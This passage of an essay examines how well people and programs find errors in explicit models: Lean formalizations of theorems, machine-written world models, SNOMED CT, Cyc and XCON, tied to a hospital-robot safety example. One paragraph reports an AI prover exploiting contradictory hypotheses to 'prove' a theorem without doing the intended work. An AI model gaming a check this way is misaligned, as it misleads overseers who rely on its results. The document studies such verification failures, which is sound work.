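| Method | Information | Accuracy on ordinary cases | Accuracy at ten times the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The rules | 100% | 100% |
| Code | Observations only | 43% | 43% |
| Neural network | Observations only | 40% | 0% |
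| Lookup of the most similar case | Observations only | 17% | 0% |

Without the rules, code was barely more accurate than the neural network on ordinary cases, but it still did much better on unusually large values. The explicit form therefore helps on its own, though most of the perfect score came from the description of the rules.

Larger language models didn't do better from observations alone. In this world, a backlog of poor code gradually causes more bugs, and randomly chosen actions rarely built up enough poor code for the effect to show. A program that picked the most informative action at each step found the right set of rules among 108 candidates after about 11 observations on average, while random actions were never enough to identify the right set in two of the five test cases. A hospital would have the same difficulty learning rules about fires, because it can't start fires to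 collect data.

Automatic verification caught only some errors. It checked that a program ran properly and respected stated constraints, such as which values a quantity may take. Every program written by one small language model passed these checks, but none was correct in every branch. Accuracy also fell quickly as more rules interacted. Programs written by a somewhat larger model, still small by 2026 standards, were 100% accurate with four interacting rules, 53% with eight and 15% with sixteen. A stronger language model would presumably handle more interacting rules accurately.

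Having the rules turned into code several times and comparing the results took little effort. Across 30 programs, disagreement with the majority identified every error and raised no false alarms. This check can't help if the description is wrong, or if every attempt contains the same misreading.

A model could reproduce ordinary runs perfectly without having the right rules. After 10,000 observations, the lookup method reproduced all eight ordinary runs perfectly, but it scored 30% on a set of cases designed to exercise every branch of the rules.

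### Branching the game from a saved state

A readable model can have errors that don't show up in ordinary runs, so a better check is to try actions that nobody has recorded. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (Shindo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that play Atari-style games. Each agent has readable rules for choosing actions and readable mechanisms for predicting their results. The system saves the game at some moment, picks a short sequence of actions, and runs the sequence in both the real game and the agent's model. Because both start from the same state, any difference comes from an error in the model or in how the system translates the screen into symbols.

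Shindo and colleagues also had a language model answer questions about each game from the contents of the agent's model. An answer needed supporting evidence in the model to count. The first column of figures below covers questions about what would happen if something were different. The other two show how often a model correctly predicted the changes in a branched game:

| Game | "What if" questions | Branched game, readable model | Branched game, decision-tree baseline |
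|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 96% | 61% | 21% |
| Seaquest | 79% | 55% | 17% |
| King Kong | 95% | 38% | 14% |

The questions and the branches don't cover the same situations, so some of the gap may exist because the questions were easier. But the King Kong model supported good answers to nearly every question and mispredicted most of what changed when the system tried the actions. A person who validated the model by asking it questions would probably have been far too confident in it.

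The readable agents still played well. In the game Kangaroo, the readable agent averaged about 104,000 points, against 3,800 for a standard neural-network agent in the same setup. Shindo and colleagues then altered the games, for example by making bombs fall faster, and gave both kinds of agent more practice. The readable agents recovered 86% to 94% of their original scores, while the neural ones recovered 53% to 66%. Being able to edit individual rules may explain this difference, but the two kinds of agent also learn in very different ways, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

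Branching gives much better evidence than replaying a log, but it requires a world that one can save and restore. One cannot, for example, restore a real hospital to its state at 2:15 to see what would have happened with the robot in the lift.

### 270 million miles

Waymo can't rerun events on a street either, and its strongest public evidence is a count of crashes. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This result holds whether or not anyone can read the software, and it challenges the view that an opaque system can't earn justified trust. None of the readable models above has a comparable record of preventing injuries.

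Waymo's driverless cars had about 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. That distance was roughly 270 million miles, which would take someone who drives 13,500 miles a year 20,000 years to cover. The only way to measure an injury rate like this is to count injuries, so passengers, pedestrians and other drivers carried the risk during those miles. Waymo also needed some other reason to believe that the cars were safe enough before the first driverless mile, when there was nothing to count.

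Even this much driving provides little evidence about very rare events. By the 3/n rule, a type of crash that had never happened in 270 million miles could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles. The miles also reflect the roads, weather and software of the time, so they are weaker evidence if Waymo moves to a new city or substantially changes how the cars drive.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so these events wouldn't appear in a count of injury crashes. A traffic officer could read and approve a one-line rule against driving around a police roadblock in seconds, but she couldn't tell from the rule whether the car would recognize a roadblock.

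## Audits of expert-written formal statements and machine-written world models

People should be best at checking a formal text when it is short and precise, and when specialists have written and reviewed it. Formal statements of mathematical theorems meet these conditions. Many mathematicians now write them in Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement is the theorem the mathematician had in mind. A well-formed statement that doesn't express what its author meant is called a misformalization. The rules of a world model can be wrong in the same way, so it is useful to know how often experts make this mistake under good conditions.

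### Fifty theorems from a leading journal

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team wrote the main results of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand over ten months. They started with the theorems that were easiest to state. For 36 of the 50, Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained all the definitions they needed. The team, which included mathematicians from a range of fields who had used Lean before, reviewed each finished statement in depth for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and misreadings of the paper.

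They then ran three AI audits on every file, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, and checked the findings themselves:

| Outcome of the AI audits | Papers |
|---|---|
| No issue of mathematical significance | 32 |
| Mistake in the formal statement | 11 |
| Assumption missing from the published theorem | 7 |

So at least 22% of the formal statements still contained a mistake after experts had written and reviewed them. Browning and colleagues don't report how many mistakes their own review had caught, so we can't calculate its detection rate. They fixed all the mistakes before releasing the dataset, and nobody had reported another by October 2026. By then, AI systems had also produced proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. The proofs show that those 40 are not false, although a statement that is weaker than its author intended can have a proof too.

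Browning and colleagues list nine papers with slips in the published theorems. Their own review caught the slips in two of these papers, and the AI audits caught those in the other seven. The reviewers' estimated detection rate is therefore about a fifth of the known cases. The papers' authors and the journal's referees had presumably missed the slips in all nine.

Nearly all of these slips are trivial. A theorem by Manjul Bhargava about polynomials is false when the degree is 2, so the formal version has to require a degree of at least 3. A theorem by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao needs a certain set to be nonempty, which the paper leaves implicit. Such gaps wouldn't mislead mathematicians, who fill them in without noticing, but for the same reason they are hard to find by reading. A fire officer might do the same with the hospital robot's first rule, that a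 powered door opens when the robot signals it. If she silently adds "as long as the power is on", she may approve the rule without noticing that it lacks this condition, which the planner will not add.

The AI audits also involved more than reading, since the instructions suggested testing special cases and trying to prove or disprove simple consequences of each statement. Anyone who tries degree 2 in Bhargava's theorem has a good chance of finding the problem, even if they would have missed it when reading.

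### Why 511 fixes is not an error rate

Formal Conjectures is a public collection of solved and unsolved research problems written in Lean. Browning and colleagues report that on October 2, 2026 it had 3,604 formalized statements and had accepted 511 fixes for misformalizations. The ratio of fixes to statements is 14%, but this isn't the share of statements that were wrong, because one statement may need several fixes and one fix may correct several statements. The count also leaves out unnoticed errors, and people have had the least time to find errors in the newest statements.

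The ratio also depends heavily on what you count. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the collection's own paper, counts 7,559 statements, including almost 3,000 supporting ones such as simple tests of definitions. It classifies 291 fixes, which would give a ratio below 4%.

An audit of a fixed set of 100 statements gives a better estimate. It found 14 that did not faithfully express their source, which the paper treats as a lower bound. The match with the 14% above is a coincidence. Seven of the 14 had minor changes but were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals. Four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The set contained no open problems, so the rate for those could differ.

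A human reviewer who knows Lean and the relevant mathematics must check every contribution to the project. Even so, most of the 291 classified errors came from translating a clear source badly. In 140 cases the formal statement misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out one of its hypotheses. In another 103, the writer overlooked how Lean treats certain types of numbers or operations.

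### A subtraction that stops at zero

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) includes a simple example of this kind of error. The problem is to find the day t, from 1 to 6, on which P = t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is day 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. In the Lean version, t is a natural number, P has the same formula, and the statement to be proved is that P equals 160 exactly when t is 2.

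Natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers. Lean has to return a natural number for every subtraction of two natural numbers, so it returns 0 whenever the usual answer would be negative. On day 2 it calculates 4 − 24 = 0 and then adds 180:

| Day | P in ordinary arithmetic | P in Lean, with t a natural number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169 | 180 |
| 2 | 160 | 180 |
| 3 | 153 | 180 |
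| 4 | 148 | 180 |
| 5 | 145 | 180 |
| 6 | 144 | 180 |

In Lean, P is 180 every day, so the claim is false and no prover can prove it. Declaring t an integer would fix the problem, as would writing the formula as t² + 180 − 12t, which most people would consider the same formula. Checking the algebra will not reveal the error, because it comes from combining an ordinary minus sign with the type of number declared earlier.

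The same mistake could make a safety check useless. Suppose a model of the hospital robot stores its battery charge and the energy needed for a trip as natural numbers, and a rule requires the charge minus the energy needed to be at least zero. In Lean, every trip would satisfy this rule, even one where the real robot would run out of power in a corridor. A fire officer who read the rule would probably think it sensible.

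### Searching for errors automatically

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to look for such errors in five collections of Lean problems for testing AI provers. For each subtraction of natural numbers, one program tries to prove from the other conditions that the result can't be negative, and reports the subtraction only if the proof fails. Others look for possible division by zero, try small values to find a counterexample, or check whether a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other.

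Contradictory hypotheses are dangerous because any statement can be proved from them. One problem concerned an infinite repeating sequence of letters and its shortest period, N. The Lean version expressed "shortest" by requiring that no number smaller than N be a period. But zero is smaller than N, and shifting any sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero counts as a period in Lean. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, and an AI prover used the contradiction to "prove" the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

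The programs produced 4,833 findings on the 10,318 problems in 13 released versions of the five collections. Of these findings, 398 were mechanically certified, for example by a counterexample. Half of the certified findings were axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, in a single collection, ProverBench.

These totals include duplicates and false alarms. Seven of the 13 versions are variants of one collection, miniF2F, and two of those contain the same statements divided up differently, so all 74 findings in them are counted twice. The findings without certificates are only warnings. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand, 42 pointed to a real gap.

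### What human readers found

People have also found many errors by comparing formal statements with their sources. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) examined the 488 competition problems in miniF2F and found that the formal and informal versions differed for more than half. Many of the formal versions made the problem easier, and 16 were impossible to prove as written. People were also much stricter than an AI judge in checking new machine translations of the problems. The judge accepted about 97% of one system's translations, while human reviewers accepted about 66%.

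In *Paper2Lean* (2026), an AI system translated 20 research papers into Lean and produced complete proofs that Lean accepted. Four specialists then compared the Lean statements with the papers and found 21 unfaithful statements across seven papers. Lean's kernel couldn't have found these errors, because each proof did establish the statement the system had written.

Careful human correction still left errors. Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 Lean statements and released two new versions of miniF2F as fully verified. Ammanamanchi and colleagues later ran their programs on both and certified eight issues in each, including three counterexamples. Human correction seems to have worked better for another collection, ProofNet, where the number of certified issues fell from five in the original version to one in the corrected version.

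Comparing a formal statement with its source also fails when the source is wrong. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a false bound that a language model translated faithfully into Lean. Only testing the bound with actual numbers caught the error, because the two texts agreed. The bound came from a set of 227 university textbook statements that *Beyond Compilation* (2026) assembled to test translation. The released dataset flags 18 of them as either false in the original or missing context. A hospital could have the same problem if a reviewer compared the robot's model with an out-of-date fire plan.

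### World models written by language models

A language model can write a world model in seconds, so human experts may increasingly have to review models that no expert has written. Machine-written formal text can also repeat errors in its source material. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,403 small programs, 903 of them incorrect. Language models wrote a formal specification for each program from its code and a description of what it should do. Some incorrect programs passed verification because the specification was too weak to expose the bug or described the buggy behavior as correct.

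Djaffal and colleagues studied machine-written world models more directly. Five language models turned descriptions into 410 stochastic games, formal models that list the players, the possible states, the actions, and the probability of each result. Some also specify what each player can observe. Of the 135 models of small games with fixed rules, 134 passed the mechanical audit, but only 28 exactly matched the researchers' reference. Pass rates were lower for the other descriptions, at 104 of 135 for open-ended situations and 125 of 140 for scenarios involving cultural norms.

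For the games with fixed rules, a program measured how closely each generated model agreed with the reference:

1. It matched up the players, states and actions, so that different names or orders didn't count as errors.
2. It followed both models for up to three moves from the start.
3. It compared which states could follow each action, how likely they were, and where the game could end.
4. It calculated the share of the reference's structure that appeared in the generated model (coverage) and the share of the generated model's structure that the reference supported (precision).

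The final score, F1, is 2cp/(c + p), where c is coverage and p is precision, so an exact match scores 1. A model that reproduces 80% of the reference but adds so much that only 20% of its own structure matches would score 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.32.

The mean score was 0.366, but the median was only 0.178 because the exact matches pulled up the mean. All five language models had higher coverage than precision, so they tended more to add structure than to omit it. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest mean score, 0.171, although all 27 of its world models passed the mechanical audit. In a bidding game with two permitted bid levels, one of its world models used four, even though the instructions had ruled out invented bids. That model, which had 101 states and scored 0.038, would have run without errors, but a planner using it would have been solving a different game.

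A low score doesn't always mean that a model is wrong, though. When Djaffal and colleagues tested their scoring method on simple models they had written by hand, one scored only 0.68 because it divided events more finely than the reference did, although it had lost almost nothing. Scores also depend on the method of comparison. A looser method, which compared collections of features without matching the whole structure, gave the same generated games an average of about 0.72. The score of 0.366 therefore doesn't mean that 63% of the typical model is false.

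Human review would help separate real errors from reasonable choices. Djaffal and colleagues have designed a review in which people read only the original description and label each feature as necessary, plausible or unacceptable, but they have not yet carried it out. Until they do, we don't know how many of the inexact models are wrong, or how many of the errors an expert would notice. The automated checklist they used in the meantime passed all 135 game models, including the one with the invented bids.

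The typical error was different in the open-ended situations, which are more like a hospital ward. For four of the five language models, 77% to 86% of what they included matched the researchers' list of expected features, but they included only 21% to 38% of the features on that list. Judged against the list, these models were more likely to leave things out than to invent them, and omissions are harder for a reader to notice.

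Some differences would be hard to notice by reading only one model. In one scenario, a robot that supports a human resources department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, without evidence. When the description placed the scenario in India, Llama 3.3 wrote a model with eight states in which the robot could go from analyzing evidence to taking action in two steps. When the description said "USA (Native American)", Llama 3.3 wrote a chain of 16 states. Djaffal and colleagues haven't established whether the difference is unjustified. But a reviewer who saw only the shorter model might find it reasonable, and would have to compare it with the longer one to learn how much the location had affected it.

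### What made the errors findable

Explicitness helped in these audits. Each confirmed mistake in a formal statement has a definite location, and repairing it may take only a few characters, such as changing a variable's type from natural number to integer. A neural network that has learned something false usually has no single line to correct. The automatic searches also depended on formal text, because a program can try small values in a theorem or look for contradictions among its hypotheses only when every symbol has an exact meaning.

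The case for relying on human reading alone is weaker. The Annals theorems were about as favorable to readers as any formal text is likely to be, and reviewers still missed mistakes in at least one statement in five. Attempts to prove statements in other collections have also exposed errors that readers missed. The Formal Conjectures team regularly runs AI provers on its statements, and people who inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly find misformalizations.

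People still have to decide what a statement was supposed to mean. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a file that defined "congruent number", a term from number theory, as "true". The file compiled without errors but contained none of the mathematics. The paper argues that no automatic test can settle whether a formal statement has the same meaning as the original, so human auditing can't be eliminated. Kevin Buzzard, one of the mathematicians behind the Annals dataset, took a similar view when an AI system proved a formal version of a problem by Paul Erdős. He wrote in the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn and Buzzard, 2025) that someone familiar with such problems first needed to confirm the statement.

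AI audits have the opposite weakness to human reviewers, because they may report too many errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the various known errors in 92 problems, but only 24% of its reports were correct. The newer models used for the Annals audits may be more precise, but people still made the final decision on their reports. So the evidence supports using programs to search for consequences that a reader would miss, and experts to judge whether those consequences are wrong.

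That combination would catch some errors in the hospital robot's model. If someone wrote the six rules in a formal language, a program that tried every position of the robot during a fire alarm would find the conflict between the lift rule and the holding-room rule. But trying every value of every variable would not reveal that the corridors have people in them, because the model has no variable for people.

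## Errors in very large knowledge bases

Anyone can read the hospital robot's six rules in a minute. Some explicit models contain millions of statements, each about as easy to read, so they are hard to check mainly because of their size. Many of these models are knowledge bases, which are collections of statements in a formal language that a program can reason from. The core of a knowledge base is often an ontology, which sets out the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them, for example that a lift is a kind of machine. Teams have maintained some knowledge bases for decades, and other researchers have searched them for mistakes.

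SNOMED CT is a clinical terminology that hospitals use to record diagnoses and procedures. Over 80 countries use it, and its international edition contains more than 378,000 concepts and 1.33 million relationships, according to Lee, Minshall and Lau (2026) in *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*. It doesn't predict what will happen to a patient, so it isn't a world model by itself, but a medical world model would need many of the same facts. One example in the documentation from SNOMED International, which owns the terminology, is a broken shin bone. In simplified form, the entry looks like this:

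| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 31978002 |
| Name | Fracture of tibia |
| Type | Disorder |
| Site | Bone structure of tibia |
| Physical change | Fracture |

People write these definitions, and a program called a classifier then arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. It can infer that a fracture of the tibia is a kind of leg fracture because another entry places the tibia in the leg. A search for leg fractures uses these "is a" relations to also return every patient with a more specific kind of leg fracture.

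A doctor could check this entry in seconds, but checking all 1.33 million relationships at one a minute would take one person about 11 years of full-time work. Missing relationships are an even bigger problem, because 378,000 concepts form about 71 billion pairs, any of which might lack a link it should have.

### Five experts, a crowd and 200 relations

*Crowdsourcing ontology verification* (Mortensen, 2015) tested whether online workers could help find errors in SNOMED CT. They did best when they saw each relation as a simple English sentence, with definitions of the medical terms. The crowd identified 39 errors among 200 relations that experts also checked. One error classified septic shock, a life-threatening drop in blood pressure caused by infection, as a kind of soft-tissue infection, although the infection often starts in the lungs. The 200 came from the more complex relations among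 common diagnoses, so SNOMED CT's overall error rate is probably lower than one in five.

Five experts provided the standard for judging the crowd. At first they disagreed almost entirely about which relations were wrong and had to work out a consensus.

Mortensen and his colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two people agree on a share A of the cases and would agree on a share C by chance, kappa is (A − C)/(1 − C). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.59 between the experts and 0.58 between the crowd and the experts, so the crowd agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

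A kappa of 0.59 still leaves a lot of disagreement about errors. Suppose two experts each call 40 of the 200 relations wrong. By chance they would agree on 68% of the relations, mostly because both would accept them. With a kappa of 0.59 they agree on 87%, but they both reject only 27 relations, and each rejects 13 that the other accepts. If their lists of errors didn't overlap at all, they would still agree on 60% of the relations, but kappa would be −0.25. The 0.59 therefore can't come from the experts' first attempt, and presumably reflects revised answers.

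This is a problem for premise 2, that an expert who understands a part will notice if it is wrong, because all five experts could read the relations. The full expert audit that Level 3 of the guaranteed safe AI plan requires could therefore find quite different errors depending on which experts the developers hire.

The crowd did much worse on the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes and their products do. A different group of experts found 16 errors there, mostly in relations about acids and metals. The crowd's AUC for spotting them was between 0.44 and 0.73, depending on the setup, compared with 0.83 on SNOMED CT and 0.5 for random guessing. Mortensen suggests giving the easy relations to a crowd so that experts have time for the difficult ones.

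### Consistent but wrong

In 2010, a classifier took 17 minutes on a desktop computer to process the whole SNOMED CT terminology, which then had about 289,000 concepts, according to Wei and Bodenreider (2010) in *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance*. They then looked at errors that human reviewers had found and the classifier had missed.

In one of these errors, SNOMED CT listed amputation and excision as separate kinds of surgical removal, and tissue samples from each as separate kinds of specimen. An expert pointed out that a sample from an amputation is a kind of surgical excision sample, since amputation is a kind of excision. The terminology was missing both the link between the procedures and the link between the specimens. Because the two omissions matched, there was no contradiction for the classifier to report.

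False statements can survive in the same way. The logic SNOMED CT used at the time gave authors no way to state that two categories never overlap, so the classifier would have accepted something entered as both a surgical procedure and a part of the body. A consistency check shows only that all the statements could be true together. For example, the first rule in the robot's model, that a powered door opens when the robot signals it, is false during a fire but doesn't contradict the other five rules.

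SNOMED International has more than 200 automated tests for new releases. They mainly check the files' format and structure, so they are better at catching badly formed entries than medical mistakes.

### Deciding where to look

Since nobody can read everything, auditors try to predict where the errors are. One method is to build a summary network, which groups concepts by the types of relationship they have. In SNOMED CT's section on specimens, for example, one group contains every concept that lists only a procedure, and another contains those that list both a procedure and a type of abnormal tissue. Reviewers read the concepts in each group together, which makes an odd entry easier to notice. An expert found the amputation error while reading a group whose main concepts were all supposed to be separate.

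Small groups tend to have more errors, perhaps because authors have paid them less attention. *Taxonomy-Based Approaches to Quality Assurance of Ontologies* collects several comparisons:

| Part of the terminology | Concepts with errors, small groups | Concepts with errors, larger groups |
|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT specimens | 10.7% | 6.8% |
| SNOMED CT procedures | 15.4% | 8.8% |
| Biological processes in a US cancer terminology | 12.2% | 4.6% |

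Auditing the small groups first finds more errors per hour, but it may leave most of the errors in place. Suppose a terminology has 10,000 concepts, a fifth of them in small groups, and the error rates are those for procedures. The small groups would contain 308 faulty concepts and the larger ones 704, so an auditor who caught every error in the small groups but read nothing else would find 30% of the faulty concepts.

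Results from samples chosen this way are also easy to misread. In *Scalable quality assurance for large SNOMED CT hierarchies using subject-based subtaxonomies*, Ochs, Geller and colleagues (2015) had three experts review 300 concepts related to bleeding, and the experts agreed that 87 (29%) were erroneous. But the researchers had picked part of the sample because they expected it to contain many errors. That part did contain significantly more errors than a control sample, which supports the method, but the 29% is not an estimate of the error rate across SNOMED CT.

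Comparing concepts with similar names can also help reveal inconsistencies. In *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy*, Agrawal (2018) compared procedures with similar names, assuming that their definitions should also be similar, and found inconsistencies in 29% of 146 concepts. This sample, too, came from places where inconsistencies were likely, and two definitions can differ in style without either being false.

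Auditors can also extract a module with only the concepts a particular application needs. *Quality assurance of the content of a large DL-based terminology* (2011) recommends reading a concept's ancestors before its descendants. A disease has far fewer ancestors than descendants, and a wrong ancestor is often obvious to a doctor.

Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011), in *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, examined the hierarchies above common diagnoses in SNOMED CT. They found that it treated diabetes as a disease of the abdomen and placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen. It also didn't list heart attack as a form of ischemic heart disease, which is caused by poor blood supply to the heart. The researchers concluded that they couldn't rely on the hierarchies for their two applications.

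Any doctor would reject these conclusions, but the mistakes behind them were harder to see. Most of the problems were systematic, and some came from SNOMED CT's general scheme for representing anatomy. In many cases Rector and colleagues could find the original mistake only by using a classifier. A reader who checked the individual definitions could have approved them without realizing what they implied.

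### What one missing link can do

One missing link in a hierarchy of 378,000 concepts can hide most of the relevant patients from a search. Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured how such errors affected searches of health records from about 7 million people in the United States. SNOMED CT had no link making osteoarthritis of the knee a kind of knee arthritis, so a search for patients with knee arthritis returned only 47,552 of the 660,907 people it should have found, or about 7%.

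A false link can be just as damaging. SNOMED CT treated every finding about the content of a person's thoughts as a disturbance in the content of thought. A search for patients with such a disturbance returned 212,681 people, all but eight of them because of the false link. These are among the worst cases, though, and errors usually have less effect on broader searches. For the knee link, searches for knee arthritis and the broader categories above it found 87% of the right patients on average.

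Someone who read the entries for knee arthritis and knee osteoarthritis might see nothing wrong, because the error was an omission. But a researcher who knew how common knee arthritis is might well have noticed that 47,552 was too few. This behavioral check could have led her to the missing link without any systematic reading.

Programs can suggest missing links by comparing names and definitions. One method that Hao and colleagues describe produced 3,228 suggestions, and an expert confirmed 89 of a random sample of 100. If the sample is representative, that method alone found nearly 2,900 real omissions. *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations* reports another 982 suspected omissions that classifiers missed. It also states that different methods tend to find different omissions and that no method can find them all, so nobody knows how many remain.

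### Audits in 2026 and the use of language models

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published a review of 58 concepts for CT scans from the Canadian edition of SNOMED CT. One member of the team, who had more than ten years of experience with the terminology, read every name and relationship and found at least one potential issue in 38 of the concepts. Most of the issues involved missing or incomplete information, inconsistent wording, or a failure to follow the editorial rules, and none was a plainly false statement.

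This reviewer could find omissions because the entries contain overlapping information. One concept was a scan of the chest, abdomen, pelvis and neck "with contrast", in which the patient receives a substance that makes tissues easier to see. Three of the four parts of the formal definition omitted the substance, but the concept's name and the fourth part both indicated that it belonged there. The robot's six rules don't overlap in this way, so nothing in them reveals that they leave out people.

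The reviewers also differed about what was wrong. When all three authors independently classified ten of the issues, they agreed on six. In some of the other cases, they saw the same mistake but labeled it differently, as incorrect, inconsistent, or a violation of the rules. These differences matter less than disagreement about whether an error exists, but they make audits hard to compare.

Language models now write some medical knowledge bases, and small audits of their output look encouraging. In *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* (2026), two clinicians rated 50 relations that a language model had inferred, and the average score was 4.84 out of 5. The sample included only the ten most frequent types of relation, with five examples of each, so it provides little evidence about rarer types. It also can't show which relations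 the model missed.

Rare subjects may be harder to get right. *Import What You Need* (2026) describes an audit of 240 templates that add medical knowledge to patient records, each with a definition and a set of relations. Two physicians reviewed them without knowing where they came from. All the relations were correct in 97% of the templates for common diagnoses and 91% of those for rare ones. Major errors occurred in one of the 120 templates for common diagnoses and three of the 120 for rare ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Rare diagnoses have the fewest patient records, so their templates are harder to check against data.

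Language models are much less reliable when they have to recall SNOMED CT's identifiers. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested how well leading models match medical terms to their identifiers. At least 20% of the identifiers they gave did not exist in the required edition, and for some models nearly 55% did not. A program can catch these errors by looking up each identifier, but a real identifier for the wrong disease is harder for a program to catch, so someone has to compare it with the original text.

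### Cyc and two million pieces of common sense

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down common sense. Medical experts who disagree can consult textbooks, but much of common sense had never been recorded. By 1995, according to *CYC*, the project had taken a person-century of effort, and people had entered about a million statements by hand. Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues report in *Knowledge Begets Knowledge* that Cyc had more than 2.2 million statements about 250,000 terms by mid-2004. Cycorp, which develops Cyc, put the total at about 25 million by 2017.

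Cyc can reject a new statement that contradicts what it already contains. For example, it blocks "Michael Witbrock is a piece of lawn furniture" because it already contains a statement that no animal is a manufactured product. But it can't block a false statement that is plausible. In one project, lightly trained contributors entered tens of thousands of useful statements about terrorist attacks, but also many incorrect ones. Witbrock and colleagues proposed accepting a fact only after several volunteers had agreed on it, or searching the web for confirmation.

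General rules were much harder to check than facts. One program derived new rules from Cyc's facts, and a reviewer could evaluate about 20 of them an hour. Only 7.5% were correct, and another 35% needed minor editing. Reviewers found rules hard to understand in the abstract and asked for concrete examples whenever possible. The team also found that its standards for a good rule were largely unwritten, and had to define them before reviewers could give consistent answers. The clinicians who rated rules about ventilated children took less than 30 seconds per rule, but they only had to compare groups of patients. Cyc's reviewers had to decide whether a rule was true in general.

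Cyc's builders gave up on making the whole knowledge base consistent and divided it into contexts, called microtheories, each with its own assumptions. For example, vampires can exist in a context about Dracula but not in one about the real world. The program looks for contradictions only among statements that apply in the same context. In *Inconsistency Monitoring in a Large Scientific Knowledge Base* (2014), Chaudhri, Katragadda and colleagues write that large knowledge bases are rarely consistent, partly because ways of describing a subject change over time. They conclude that such a system needs a way to make useful inferences despite its contradictions.

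Contexts would help with the robot's first rule, that powered doors open on request. That rule could belong to a context for normal operation, and the opposite rule to a context for fires. A reader would then have to check that each rule is in the right context and that the planner changes contexts when the alarm sounds. Reading the rules isn't enough for the second check, because it depends on how the program uses them.

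The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc a catastrophic failure because it seemed to need an endless supply of handwritten knowledge. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are more sympathetic to the aim of giving computers common sense, objected in 2015 that no one had published a comprehensive evaluation of what Cyc contained and could do. People and programs expanded Cyc from one million statements to 25 million, but that count doesn't measure what share of the statements were true.

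### XCON's changing rules

Even a correct rule may not stay correct for long. XCON was a program that Digital Equipment Corporation used from 1980 to configure its computers. It checked each customer's order for missing parts and worked out how to fit everything together. Its rules were readable statements of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". Witbrock and colleagues name XCON among the successes that created enthusiasm for AI in the early 1980s.

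XCON began with fewer than a thousand rules. By 1987 it had about 6,200, and Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that about half of them changed every year. Engineers had to keep revising the rules because Digital kept releasing new products. If an auditor had taken a year to read all the rules, many of the auditor's notes would have been out of date by the end.

The rules also affected each other in ways that were hard to see. Suppose one rule puts a disk drive in any free slot, and an engineer adds another that puts a new, hotter drive next to the fan. Each rule is sensible by itself, but if the program applies the older rule first, it may fill the slot next to the fan with an ordinary drive and leave no suitable place for the hotter one. The order in which XCON applied its rules depended partly on which conditions were true at the time, so nobody could determine it by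 reading the list of rules. Digital eventually reorganized the rules with a method that made the order of the steps explicit.

### Repairing a located error

Defenders of explicit models can reply that once people find an error, they can at least fix it individually, as they did with the misformalized theorems. In SNOMED CT, an editor can add or remove a single link.

One repair can also fix many errors. When Wei and Bodenreider added the missing link between amputation and excision, the classifier automatically added the matching link between the specimens. Rector and colleagues found that correcting an original mistake usually repaired similar problems elsewhere. They tested their corrections by running the classifier again and confirming that the changes had only the intended effects. The work took less than three person-months, although they didn't attempt a complete audit.

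Spreading corrections automatically is also risky, because a mistaken edit spreads the same way. Wei and Bodenreider note that experts tend to concentrate on a small part of the terminology and may not foresee how a change will affect the rest. Rector and colleagues therefore recommend keeping tests for every known problem and running them after each major set of changes, as programmers do with software.

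SNOMED CT's editors have fixed many errors. The terminology's scientific director confirmed every error that one group of auditors had reported in the section on specimens, and later releases included his corrections. In a broader study, Hao and colleagues collected 812 links that experts had confirmed were missing from editions between 2015 and 2022. By September 2023, SNOMED CT had gained 368 of them, or 45%. The link between knee osteoarthritis and knee arthritis was still missing.

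## Finding errors in climate and epidemic simulators

Adding a known missing link to SNOMED CT takes one change, but simulator maintainers often know that something is wrong long before they know where. For example, if a climate model produces too much rain over one continent, its developers have to work out which of its many parts is responsible. Every part is readable code that some experts understand, but philosophers of science have disagreed since 2010 about whether that is enough to find the faulty part.

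### The parts of a climate model

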